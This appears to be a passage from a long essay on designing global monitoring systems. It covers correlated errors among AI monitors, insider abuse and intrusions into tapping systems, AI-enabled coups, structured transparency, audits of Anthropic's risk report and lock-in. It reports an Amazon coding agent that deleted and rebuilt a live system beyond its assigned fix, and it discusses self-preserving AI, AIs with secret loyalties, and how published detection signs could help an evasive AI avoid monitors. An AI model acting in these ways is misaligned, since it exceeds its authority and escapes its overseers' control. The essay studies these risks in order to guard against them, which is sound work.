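A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several supposedly separate safeguards at once. Two monitors might depend on the same power supply or camera, or receive the same faulty software update, as millions of computers did in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. Engineers often represent this with the beta-factor model. If each monitor fails with probability p, and a share β of its failures come from a cause that also disables the other, then:

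P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both monitors fail separately. With p = 1 per cent and β = 10 per cent, the total is 0.1 per cent plus 0.0081 per cent, or about 0.11 per cent. This is about eleven times the 0.01 per cent expected if the monitors failed independently. In the global example, a system that acted on either monitor's flag would miss about nine plotters a year, compared with fewer than one under independence.

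Adding more monitors would barely help. In the simplest extension of the model, where a shared cause disables every monitor, each added monitor shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. Ten monitors would still miss eight plotters. To bring the expected number of missed plotters below one with three monitors, designers would have to reduce β to about 1.2 per cent.

Shared causes weaken the rule that both monitors must agree even more. If a tenth of each monitor's false alarms had a shared cause, the number of innocent people flagged by both would rise from 8,000 to about 806,000. Only about one flag in 104 would then be correct. The effect is larger here because the false-alarm rate is lower than the miss rate, so two independent monitors would very seldom both wrongly flag the same person.

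The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared fault disables every monitor, while a real fault might disable two out of five. β is also hard to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that two monitors jointly miss no more than one plot in 10,000 would take about 30,000 real plots without a joint miss. Designers therefore have to look for evidence from systems that are easier to test.

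### Programs written separately

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes the classic experiment, in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote the same missile-defence program without discussing it. The program had to decide whether simulated radar reflections came from a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. Every version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they had already checked thoroughly.

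Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from both universities shared faults, so the students had not simply picked up the same habits from one teacher. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

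Some advocates of writing several versions of a program attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it. The study had concluded only that the combined system may be less reliable than predicted by assuming that the programs fail independently, and that voting among them might still be useful. Knight and Leveson also warned that other applications might give different results.

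Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their 69 attempts passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together in 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Agents from several companies made the same mistake about circles, and it appeared in all three programming languages. OpenAI's Codex was the only agent with no later failures among its programs that passed the first 200 tests.

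Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. A large part of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173. No group failed more than 419 times, so voting protected well against an unusually bad program, but it could not remove a fault shared by two members of a group.

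Voting also cannot correct a bad rule. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out, however many models vote, they judge against a specification that they did not write and cannot question. If five monitors are all told to flag anyone who grows disease-causing microbes without a licence, all five will flag an unlicensed village doctor who grows them to diagnose patients.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

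Monitors bought from different companies may still make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models agree when they are wrong, using two public sets of results on multiple-choice questions. One set covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time in the first set and 42 per cent in the second. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33 and 13 per cent of the time.

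Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how this could affect job applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then imagined 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, but the result suggests how all AI monitors might flag the same innocent person. An appeal to another company's model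 would then be of little use.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two very accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so the measure removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

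A value of 0 means two models agree no more than their accuracy would predict, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

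Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge marked a smaller model from its own family as right 71 per cent of the time and a rival as right 67 per cent of the time, although the rival scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 per cent against 41 per cent. This correlation does not prove that similarity caused the higher marks. Still, an AI that reviews another monitor's reports may well approve mistakes it would have made itself.

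Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98 per cent of the time, but it was right only 93.3 per cent of the time. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent.

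Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of independent judges. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, then:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three leading models, ρ was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller, openly available models were equivalent to about 3.5. This effective number summarises how much separate information the votes contain, but it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

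Combining strong and weak models gave more independent votes but did not always make the majority more accurate. A panel of six leading models and five smaller ones had an effective number of 3.8 independent votes, yet its majority was right in 91.5 per cent of the 400 cases, fewer than the three leading models alone. On a second set of questions, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 per cent against 68. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 per cent. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

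The least useful approach is to ask the same model several times. When Li and Hai did this, the typical correlation between its tendencies to err was almost perfect, and voting gained practically nothing. Between openly available models from different families it was about 0.6. In the simplest version of their theory, where every model is right with probability a, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is:

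Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) ÷ √ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ here is the correlation between those underlying tendencies. If each model is right 80 per cent of the time and ρ is 0.6, even an unlimited number of models together would be wrong about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for one.

Designers can at least choose models that differ in practice. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used data compression to estimate how differently 38 models produce their output. The estimate helped predict which pairs would fail together, even after accounting for the models' abilities and how similar their answers were in meaning. But nobody has measured shared errors on the task that matters here, recognising real plots among millions of harmless hobbies, so the 10 per cent figure for β could be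 far too low.

### Two different kinds of sensor

The United States confirms missile warnings with two kinds of sensor that depend on different physics, a practice called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars later detect radio waves that bounce off the missiles. Sunlight on a cloud may resemble exhaust in satellite data, but it does not produce a radar echo moving along a missile's path.

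Two AI models that analyze the same satellite image have no such protection. The misleading sunlight affects the input to both, and if they were trained on similar examples, they may well interpret it the same way. Even perfect models could not recover information missing from the image.

In the brewer's case too, a second AI that sees the same pictures and always agrees with the first would leave the probability that she is preparing a weapon at 2 per cent. A laboratory test of the liquid in her flask could change that probability greatly. Suppose the test detects 95 per cent of dangerous cultures and gives a false positive for 1 per cent of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a negative result would reduce the probability to about 0.1 per cent, and a positive one would raise it to 66 per cent. Taking a sample is more trouble than running more software, but it provides evidence that the pictures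 don't.

Confirming a missile warning with a second sensor takes time, because a radar cannot detect a missile until it comes into range. If confirmation requires both sensors, an attacker could prevent it by disabling one. Different sensors can also feed the same faulty computer, as they did in the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

Sensors that rely on different physics also don't reveal anyone's intentions. The Norwegian scientific rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995 was a real rocket, so satellites and radars could both have detected it correctly. Similarly, a camera and a DNA test might both correctly show that a laboratory holds anthrax, but not what its staff want it for.

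### Sagan's argument against adding safeguards

Scott Sagan, the political scientist who studied the nuclear false alarms, argues that extra safeguards can make a dangerous organisation less safe. They add complexity, let people leave the work to one another, and encourage risks that people would otherwise avoid.

The Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan shows the danger of complexity. In 1966 a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can reduce a system's reliability by increasing the number of components. Adding people can also make a system less reliable. If each guard at a weapons store had a one in 1,000 chance of secretly working for terrorists, the chance of at least one traitor would be about 1 per cent with ten guards and nearly 10 per cent with a hundred.

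People may also work less carefully when they know that somebody else will check. If a careful reviewer working alone misses 10 per cent of plotters, only 1 per cent would get past two equally careful and independent reviewers. But if each relied on the other and missed 35 per cent, about 12 per cent would get past both, which is more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

The most serious problem for a global monitor may be that redundancy encourages risk-taking. A government with three monitors might decide that it no longer needs human review, or that it can safely send armed drones whenever all three agree. If it assumed that the monitors were independent, each with the false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent used earlier, it would expect all three to flag the same innocent person once in a billion cases. But if a tenth of the false alarms had a cause common to all three, this would happen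 about once in 10,000 cases, and the government would be underestimating the danger by a factor of 100,000.

Sagan identifies ways redundancy can fail, but he does not show that the harm usually outweighs the benefit. The extra route that took sensor data around NORAD's computers was very useful in 1979 and 1980, and voting reduced failures among the programs that AI agents wrote. His argument is a good reason to test the whole organisation before and after adding a safeguard, using planted cases to count what each reviewer misses. A test of the software alone will not reveal whether the people in the system have become careless.

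### One central monitor or many

All the monitors considered so far could belong to a single organisation. A more radical form of redundancy would divide the monitoring among several organisations, so that no single error could affect the whole system and no single official could control it.

Turchin and colleagues describe a network of many advanced AIs that watch each other. They expect the network's combined intelligence to exceed that of any single rogue AI, at least for long enough to stop it, and compare it to an immune system that prevents one cancerous cell from growing without limit. The AIs would also have different goals, so if the designers of one had made a terrible mistake, the others could still protect what that AI overlooked. A single AI Nanny with the same mistake would have no rival to correct it.

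This protection depends on real differences between the AIs. Turchin and colleagues list copying the first AI many times as one way to increase the number and diversity of AIs, but Li and Hai's results suggest that copies would add very little diversity. Turchin and colleagues also doubt that the network would be stable, because it might collapse into war between the AIs or end with one of them in charge. Even a stable network could be too slow to stop an AI that quickly made a dangerous virus in one place.

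*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann) proposes a decentralised system in which the monitors also monitor each other. The system would look for biological weapons and for future weapons built atom by atom. Automated agents would process the data and show it to people only when it met criteria that everyone had agreed in advance. Anyone could inspect the design, and if one monitor malfunctioned, the others would immediately take physical action against it.

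An open design lets outsiders find faults, and no country would have to trust another's secret program. But if every country ran the same open software, a flaw that inspectors missed would be in every monitor. It might be better to publish one set of rules and have several teams write separate programs to apply it, though Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that this would not remove every shared fault.

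Mutual monitoring also creates false alarms. If 190 countries each ran a monitor that checked all the others, there would be 35,910 ongoing checks. If each check wrongly reported a malfunction once in a thousand years, there would still be about 36 false reports a year. Immediate physical action on any one of them could start a war. Requiring several countries to agree before acting would prevent most such mistakes, but it would slow the response, and an error in shared software could cause most of the monitors to falsely report a malfunction in the same country's monitor.

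Peterson and colleagues accept that checks and balances would make the system slower and less efficient, but consider this worthwhile to avoid something much worse. They are less confident about how to start the system. Every country would have to switch on its part at the same time, because a country that was ready early might attack the others before they had any protection. Even countries that wanted peace might strike first out of fear, and the researchers "see no simple answer" to this problem. A central monitor that one country built alone would pose the same danger.

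Separate monitors also need to share information. If a developer divided a forbidden training run among several countries, a central monitor could add the pieces together, but national monitors could do so only by exchanging records, which would bring back the fear of espionage.

The monitors must also be able to reach a decision. A system might have ten regional monitors and require six to agree before anyone uses force. If each were unavailable on a tenth of days, independently of the others, fewer than six would be working on less than one day a year on average. But if five of the regions belonged to one alliance and withdrew together, the remaining five could not authorise a response, however clear the threat.

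## Who controls the system: misuse, intrusion and limits on access

Even if the High-tech Panopticon worked as intended, with accurate software, careful reviewers and a sensible rule, it would hold a record of what the home brewer told her doctor, whom she met and where she slept. Better detection makes the system more dangerous if someone misuses it, because software that can find one plotter among a million people can also find a journalist's source or everyone who attended a meeting.

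Those who lawfully control the monitoring system may turn it to new purposes, staff may use it for their own purposes, and outsiders may break in.

### New purposes for old data

In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app and a small wearable token that recorded which other users had been nearby. Ministers said officials would use the data only to trace people exposed to Covid-19. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data under existing criminal procedure law. They had done so in a murder investigation. Nearly 80 per cent of residents were using the system by then. After a public outcry, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

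Nobody had broken the law, because an older legal power covered the new data as soon as they existed. The minister who made the original promise later said that he had not thought of that power. This kind of expansion is hard to resist because each new use has a purpose few people would object to, such as solving a murder, and costs almost nothing once the sensors are paid for.

Extending a monitor to common offences would also make it easier for officials to punish their critics. If one adult in ten had broken some minor rule, a system that made no errors would flag hundreds of millions of people. Courts could not try them all, so officials would choose whom to prosecute, and could single out critics who had broken a rule without inventing a charge.

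A law that limits the monitor's purpose should therefore explicitly override powers granted by earlier laws. Deleting data quickly also limits misuse. TraceTogether kept its records for 25 days, so a new government with bad intentions would have inherited less than a month of them.

### Abuse by insiders

In September 2013, George Ellard, inspector general of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, sent Senator Charles Grassley a list of 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. One person searched for six email addresses belonging to an American ex-girlfriend on the first day with access to the system. A routine review caught this within days. Another employee targeted the phone numbers of nine foreign women between 1998 and 2003. The agency found out because a woman he was involved with suspected he was listening to her calls and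 told a colleague.

Twelve is a small number for such a large agency, but it includes only the people who were caught. The global system in the earlier calculation needed about 65,000 reviewers. If one in a thousand misused their access each year, there would be about 65 cases, and some of the victims might be hiding from a violent former partner.

Random checks are poor at catching a single improper search. If auditors examined 1 per cent of all searches, somebody who made one improper search would have a 1 per cent chance of being caught, rising to about 6 per cent for six searches and 63 per cent for a hundred. It would be safer to stop reviewers from searching at all, and show them a person's feed only when the software had flagged that person. This would not restrain the engineers who maintain the software, because they could make it flag anyone.

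### The Greek telephone interceptions

Telephone networks have a built-in function for tapping calls, because governments require companies to carry out warrants. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used this function in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 mobile phones, including those of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and senior ministers. The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007).

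The equipment supplier, Ericsson, had included the tapping function in a software upgrade. Vodafone had not bought the separate product for managing and logging lawful taps, so the network could tap calls without creating the logs that would have revealed an unauthorised tap.

Ericsson discovered the operation by accident in early 2005, when it investigated a problem with text messages and found the intruders' software. Vodafone had the software removed before the authorities could trace who was listening. The removal warned the intruders and ended the best chance of identifying them. Staff also discarded other evidence while routinely clearing out old records. The public learned of the affair in February 2006, and a Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million later that year. In 2015, Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy employee.

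### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that US officials link to China's government. In 2024 investigators found that the group had broken into several of the largest American telecommunications companies. By December a White House official, Anne Neuberger, put the number at nine. China denied responsibility.

In a joint statement that November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

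That last theft is especially damaging because a foreign intelligence service can use a list of the people the United States is tapping to learn which of its agents the Americans have discovered and which they have not. A 1994 law requires American companies to be able to carry out such taps. Officials have not established publicly whether the hackers got in through the tapping systems or reached them later, but in either case a foreign power had access to what the companies had collected for the police.

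Officials afterwards advised using encrypted messaging that even the telecommunications companies could not read. The FBI had complained for years that such encryption kept it from reading criminals' messages.

Both cases involved systems far smaller than a global monitor. The Greek intruders listened in on about 100 phones, while someone inside the High-tech Panopticon could watch eight billion people. An intruder who could change the data as well as read them could remove the flag on an accomplice or flag a rival. If the chance of such a break-in were 2 per cent a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 64 per cent.

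### A proposed watch on AI, and its value to attackers

Even a modest monitoring body would attract attackers. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose an international organisation to watch for AI systems operating outside human control. It would look for agents that escape and acquire computers or money for themselves, and for agents that stay where their owners put them but gradually exceed their instructions. They consider the first danger less immediate. One of their examples of the second is an Amazon coding agent that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

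The organisation would draw mainly on public evidence, such as conversations that users post online, incident databases and records of chip purchases. Governments, universities and individuals could contribute. It would have no power to regulate anyone or respond to an emergency. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that it would need about $50 million for its first two or three years. They want most of this to come from charitable foundations, because an organisation that depended on AI companies for money or computing could not judge those companies independently. They would also cap the share from any one funder or region.

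They warn that the body would become a "high-value target". Spies would want the intelligence it had gathered, and an AI trying to preserve itself might treat the monitor as a threat. The danger from spies is well established, as Salt Typhoon shows, but the danger from a self-preserving AI is more speculative. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test their methods on real cases of lost control because nobody has confirmed one.

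Publishing the signs that analysts look for would help an evasive AI, or its makers, avoid showing them. One proposal is to publish the general method and restrict the details to practitioners, but outsiders would then find it harder to check whether the monitoring organisation was doing its job.

Attackers would have reason to steal such a body's information but little reason to take control of the body itself, because it could not arrest anyone or shut anything down. This is an advantage over Bostrom's or Goertzel's system, but it could shrink over time. Bollinger and colleagues expect the most revealing evidence to be in the private records of cloud companies and AI developers, and they want regulators to open up access to those records. Each new source would make the body better at its work but also more attractive to attackers.

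### Enforcement that needs nobody's cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to obey them, civil servants to carry out their orders, and workers to keep the economy running. If enough of these people refuse, the ruler falls. AI that could do all their jobs would remove this restraint, and a very small group, or one person, could seize a country and hold it.

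The analysis concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots that can replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues said in April 2025 that such AI was far beyond the systems of the time. They do not estimate how many leaders would attempt a coup. They expect the most likely culprit to start by seeking a much more moderate amount of power.

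A global monitor could make such an attempt much easier. Suppose a ruler wanted to use a system with human staff to detain 1,000 opposition organisers, and needed 1,000 officials to approve the flags, make the arrests and guard the prisoners. If each official had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of warning the press, the chance of at least one warning would be over 99 per cent. If AI and robots did the same work under ten engineers, each with the same chance of warning the press, that figure would fall to about 5 per cent.

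There would be enough AI workers to do the monitoring. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion of them, if each needed as much computation as a human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of 10,000. There would be one AI worker for every 8,000 people in the world at the low end, and more than one per person at the high end. The earlier example had one human reviewer for every 120,000 people.

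Davidson and colleagues say an AI has a singular loyalty if it obeys one leader above the law. They also worry about secret loyalties, where an AI appears to serve the public but covertly serves whoever built it. A monitor with a secret loyalty might catch every plotter except those working for its maker. Testing it with planted cases would not reveal the loyalty unless one of the cases involved the maker. If the monitor then helped to build its successor, it could pass the loyalty on. Researchers have already trained models that hide a behaviour until a chosen signal appears, but nobody has shown that an AI can act on a hidden loyalty all the way to a real seizure of power.

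The remaining danger on their list is exclusive access, in which a few people control AI much more capable than anyone else's. A monitor that enforced limits on AI could create this situation, because its operators would probably need advanced AI to prevent everyone else from building it.

The need for human cooperation has often been a weak safeguard against misuse. Officials in Xinjiang carried out mass detention based on a simple computer system's suggestions, and there was no general refusal. A well-designed AI might be a more reliable safeguard than frightened officials, and Davidson and colleagues recommend building AI that follows the law and refuses to help with a coup. But that protection depends on who can update the AI. A government has to replace disobedient officials one at a time, whereas whoever controls the AI can change the rules for every copy in a single update.

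Davidson and colleagues want independent groups to test models and to search their training data and code for secret loyalties. They also say security measures should hold even against an AI company's own senior executives. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and no one person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. The same rules would suit automated police.

They accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but reply that removing some would require the consent of others, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never try. They think the measures could reduce the risk to very low levels, but no evidence yet supports a claim that strong. They also advise against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Supporters of a global monitor would say centralisation is necessary for that purpose, so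 the advice does not settle whether to build one.

### Divided authority and records that operators cannot alter

The usual way to restrain a dangerous power is to divide it. A monitoring system could require at least three of five keyholders to approve before it showed anyone a recording or sent the police. If each had a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be about 0.12 per cent.

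That calculation rests on the same assumption as the earlier one about several AI monitors. If there were a 1 per cent chance that one leader would replace all five keyholders with loyalists, the total risk would be at least 1 per cent, more than eight times the calculated figure. Five officials from one ministry provide little more protection than one. Different parliaments, courts or countries should appoint the keyholders, and no single institution should be able to dismiss them all. As with the regional monitors, division can also slow or block a response in an emergency, because too few keyholders may be available to approve it.

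Keyholders need to know what the operators have been doing, but a log is of little use if an operator who misused the system can edit it afterwards. Engineers can make such edits detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single letter changes. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If an operator rewrote Monday's entry, its fingerprint would no longer match the one in Tuesday's entry, and correcting Tuesday's entry would create the same mismatch with Wednesday's. Outside bodies keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, so the operator cannot rebuild the whole chain unnoticed.

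Web browsers have relied for years on public logs of this kind to expose fraudulent security certificates. But the log only proves that nobody changed an entry after writing it. An operator can still write a false reason for a search, or use a route that creates no entry, like the one in the Greek network. The safest design makes the log a condition of access, so that the system will not decrypt a recording until outsiders have confirmed that they hold the entry. Somebody also has to read the log, which takes staff and money every year.

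### Structured transparency

Bostrom's remedy, structured transparency, controls what people can learn from the data as well as who may look at it. It arranges the flow of information so that people can learn the answer to an agreed question and nothing else. Synthetic DNA screening is a working example. A company wants to check whether a customer's order matches a dangerous sequence without revealing the customer's design, and the keeper of the dangerous sequences does not want to publish a list that terrorists could use.

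In a simplified version of the solution, the company turns the sequence into a number, h, and raises it to a secret power, r. The keeper sees only this scrambled number, raises it to another secret power, k, and sends it back. The company then undoes its own power, which leaves hᵏ. The keeper has already raised every entry on the list to the power k, so the company can look for hᵏ among the entries without being able to read them.

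The arithmetic uses remainders, which make the secret powers hard to work out. Suppose both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 23, and h is 3, r is 4 and k is 5. The company sends 12, the remainder of 3⁴. The keeper calculates 12⁵ and returns the remainder, 18. The company undoes its own power by calculating 18³, which leaves 13. This is also the remainder of 3⁵, so if the sequence is on the list, the company will find 13 there. Anyone could find the secret powers in this small example by trial and error, so real systems use numbers dozens of digits long. SecureDNA, a non-profit foundation, offers DNA companies a free screening service based on the same idea. It divides the secret key among several servers so that no single operator holds it.

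*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general theory and distinguishes five requirements. The inputs should stay private, and the answer should not reveal them. Both sides should be able to check that the inputs are genuine and that the computation was correct. People also need a way to control who may use the system and for what. In the DNA example, the mathematics keeps the order private, but it cannot prove that the sequence the company later ships is the one it checked.

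With this method, the brewer's tag in the High-tech Panopticon might analyse its own video and report only whether it had seen signs of a dangerous culture. The footage would stay on the tag unless three of the five keyholders agreed to open it. An intruder at the monitoring station would then find a list of flags instead of video of eight billion people.

Techniques of this kind cannot ensure that the agreed question is a good one. A government could use the system to check whether each tag's wearer had attended an unregistered church, and the system would answer just as efficiently, without exposing anything else. Such techniques might even make broad surveillance more acceptable by making it seem harmless. Combining the answers to thirty-three well-chosen yes-or-no questions is enough to single out one person among eight billion, so the keyholders would have to limit how many questions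 anyone could ask. If the tags accepted software updates from a single office, that office could also change the question for everyone overnight.

The techniques differ greatly in how ready they are for use. Checking whether an item is on a list is routine, and Google and Apple use related methods to warn people about stolen passwords. Analysing encrypted video from billions of cameras would cost far more than anyone could afford. A tag that does its own analysis is more practical, but people would have to trust its hardware.

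The tools for checking how countries use AI chips fall between these extremes, since many are still unbuilt or untested. Baker and colleagues, who set out the six layers of verification, warn that without restraint such checks could centralise information and power. They recommend using techniques that protect confidential data and inspecting only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would exclude ordinary users. They are particularly cautious about equipment that can enforce a rule as well as check it, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. They expect that, for now, a determined state could get around the technical layers.

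### Outside audit: METR and Anthropic

Outsiders also need to check whether a system's owners are telling the truth about it. AI companies have begun to allow such checks, and the results give some idea of what an audit of a monitoring body could achieve.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, assesses the dangers of the AI company's own models. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company's safeguards would probably stop most serious harm. Claude, Anthropic's own AI, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

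Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR, a US non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes after the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

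Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and much less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

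That last finding shows that even a limited audit can reveal something the public could not have discovered. The main conclusion, that the system is safe because it is weak, would be little comfort with a global monitor. That conclusion would stop being true when somebody upgraded the system, and it could never apply to a monitor that already had the power to arrest people.

An audit that would probably miss a fault gives little reassurance when it finds none. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a monitoring system has a serious hidden fault, and that auditors never report a fault that does not exist. If they would detect a real one half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 5.3 per cent. If they would detect it only a fifth of the time, the chance is still 8.2 per cent. Faults can stay hidden from a system's owners. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, the company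 went eleven months without noticing a gap in the software that screens for chemical and biological dangers.

Two weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much better access. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This time Anthropic removed a good deal from the published text. METR could say when a removal affected its conclusions, but readers could not judge the missing evidence. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder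 to check, but defended them because the details could have shown competitors how to go faster.

Anthropic has since gone further. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six have company laptops and office space, and can see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see. Anthropic gave up its right to block their findings. It can still ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, but the researchers may say publicly what kind of material they removed and whether they thought the removal was justified. The company compares their role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently inside large banks.

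Bank inspectors, however, have legal authority. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the AI companies' arrangements are voluntary, and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and publish. Anthropic will also pay another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already has a joint business. A body with worldwide police powers would need auditors whom it did not choose or pay and could not dismiss. Those auditors would become a target for spies, since they would have access to much of the monitor's data.

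Auditors also need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies seldom make standardised claims that could be proved false, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. The people running a monitoring system could avoid part of this difficulty by making narrower promises than a promise never to abuse the system, which nobody can audit. For example, they could promise that fewer than one search in 10,000 would lack a valid reason. If auditors checked 30,000 randomly chosen searches and found a valid reason for every one, then by the rule of three they could be 95 per cent confident that the promise was true, provided that the log was complete and they could recognise a false reason.

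## Lock-in: how monitoring could make a bad order permanent

Keyholders, logs and outside auditors restrain a monitoring system only while someone can replace the people who run it. If those people can use the system to stay in charge, a bad order could outlast everyone who agreed to it.

The extreme case is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code, if enough people followed it and favoured others who did the same. It need not be oppressive, and its inhabitants could live very differently from one another, as people do in a liberal state.

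The High-tech Panopticon might make a bad political order permanent, because the body that ran it could see almost any challenge coming and send police to stop it. A system that only screened purchases of synthetic DNA would be far too limited to do that.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, and that a good one could end arms races that separate states cannot stop. The danger he sees is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one country adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals may overtake it, some of its people leave, foreign inventions gradually reach it, and its reformers can point to better-run neighbours. A bad singleton would face none of these outside pressures, because it has no rivals or neighbours. He suggests that a good singleton might reduce this risk by keeping its regions different.

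### A ruler, a set of values or a mistake

Lock-in can keep a ruler, whether a person, family or party, in power with nobody able to remove them. This can happen even if everyone knows that the government is bad, including the officials who serve it.

Monitoring can also preserve values even as rulers change. Suppose the governments of 1700 had built a global monitor to protect the social order. Most of them accepted slavery and treated some religious beliefs as crimes, so the monitor would have reported the first meetings of abolitionists as a threat. This could have happened without any tyrants, as long as the people involved were sure they were right.

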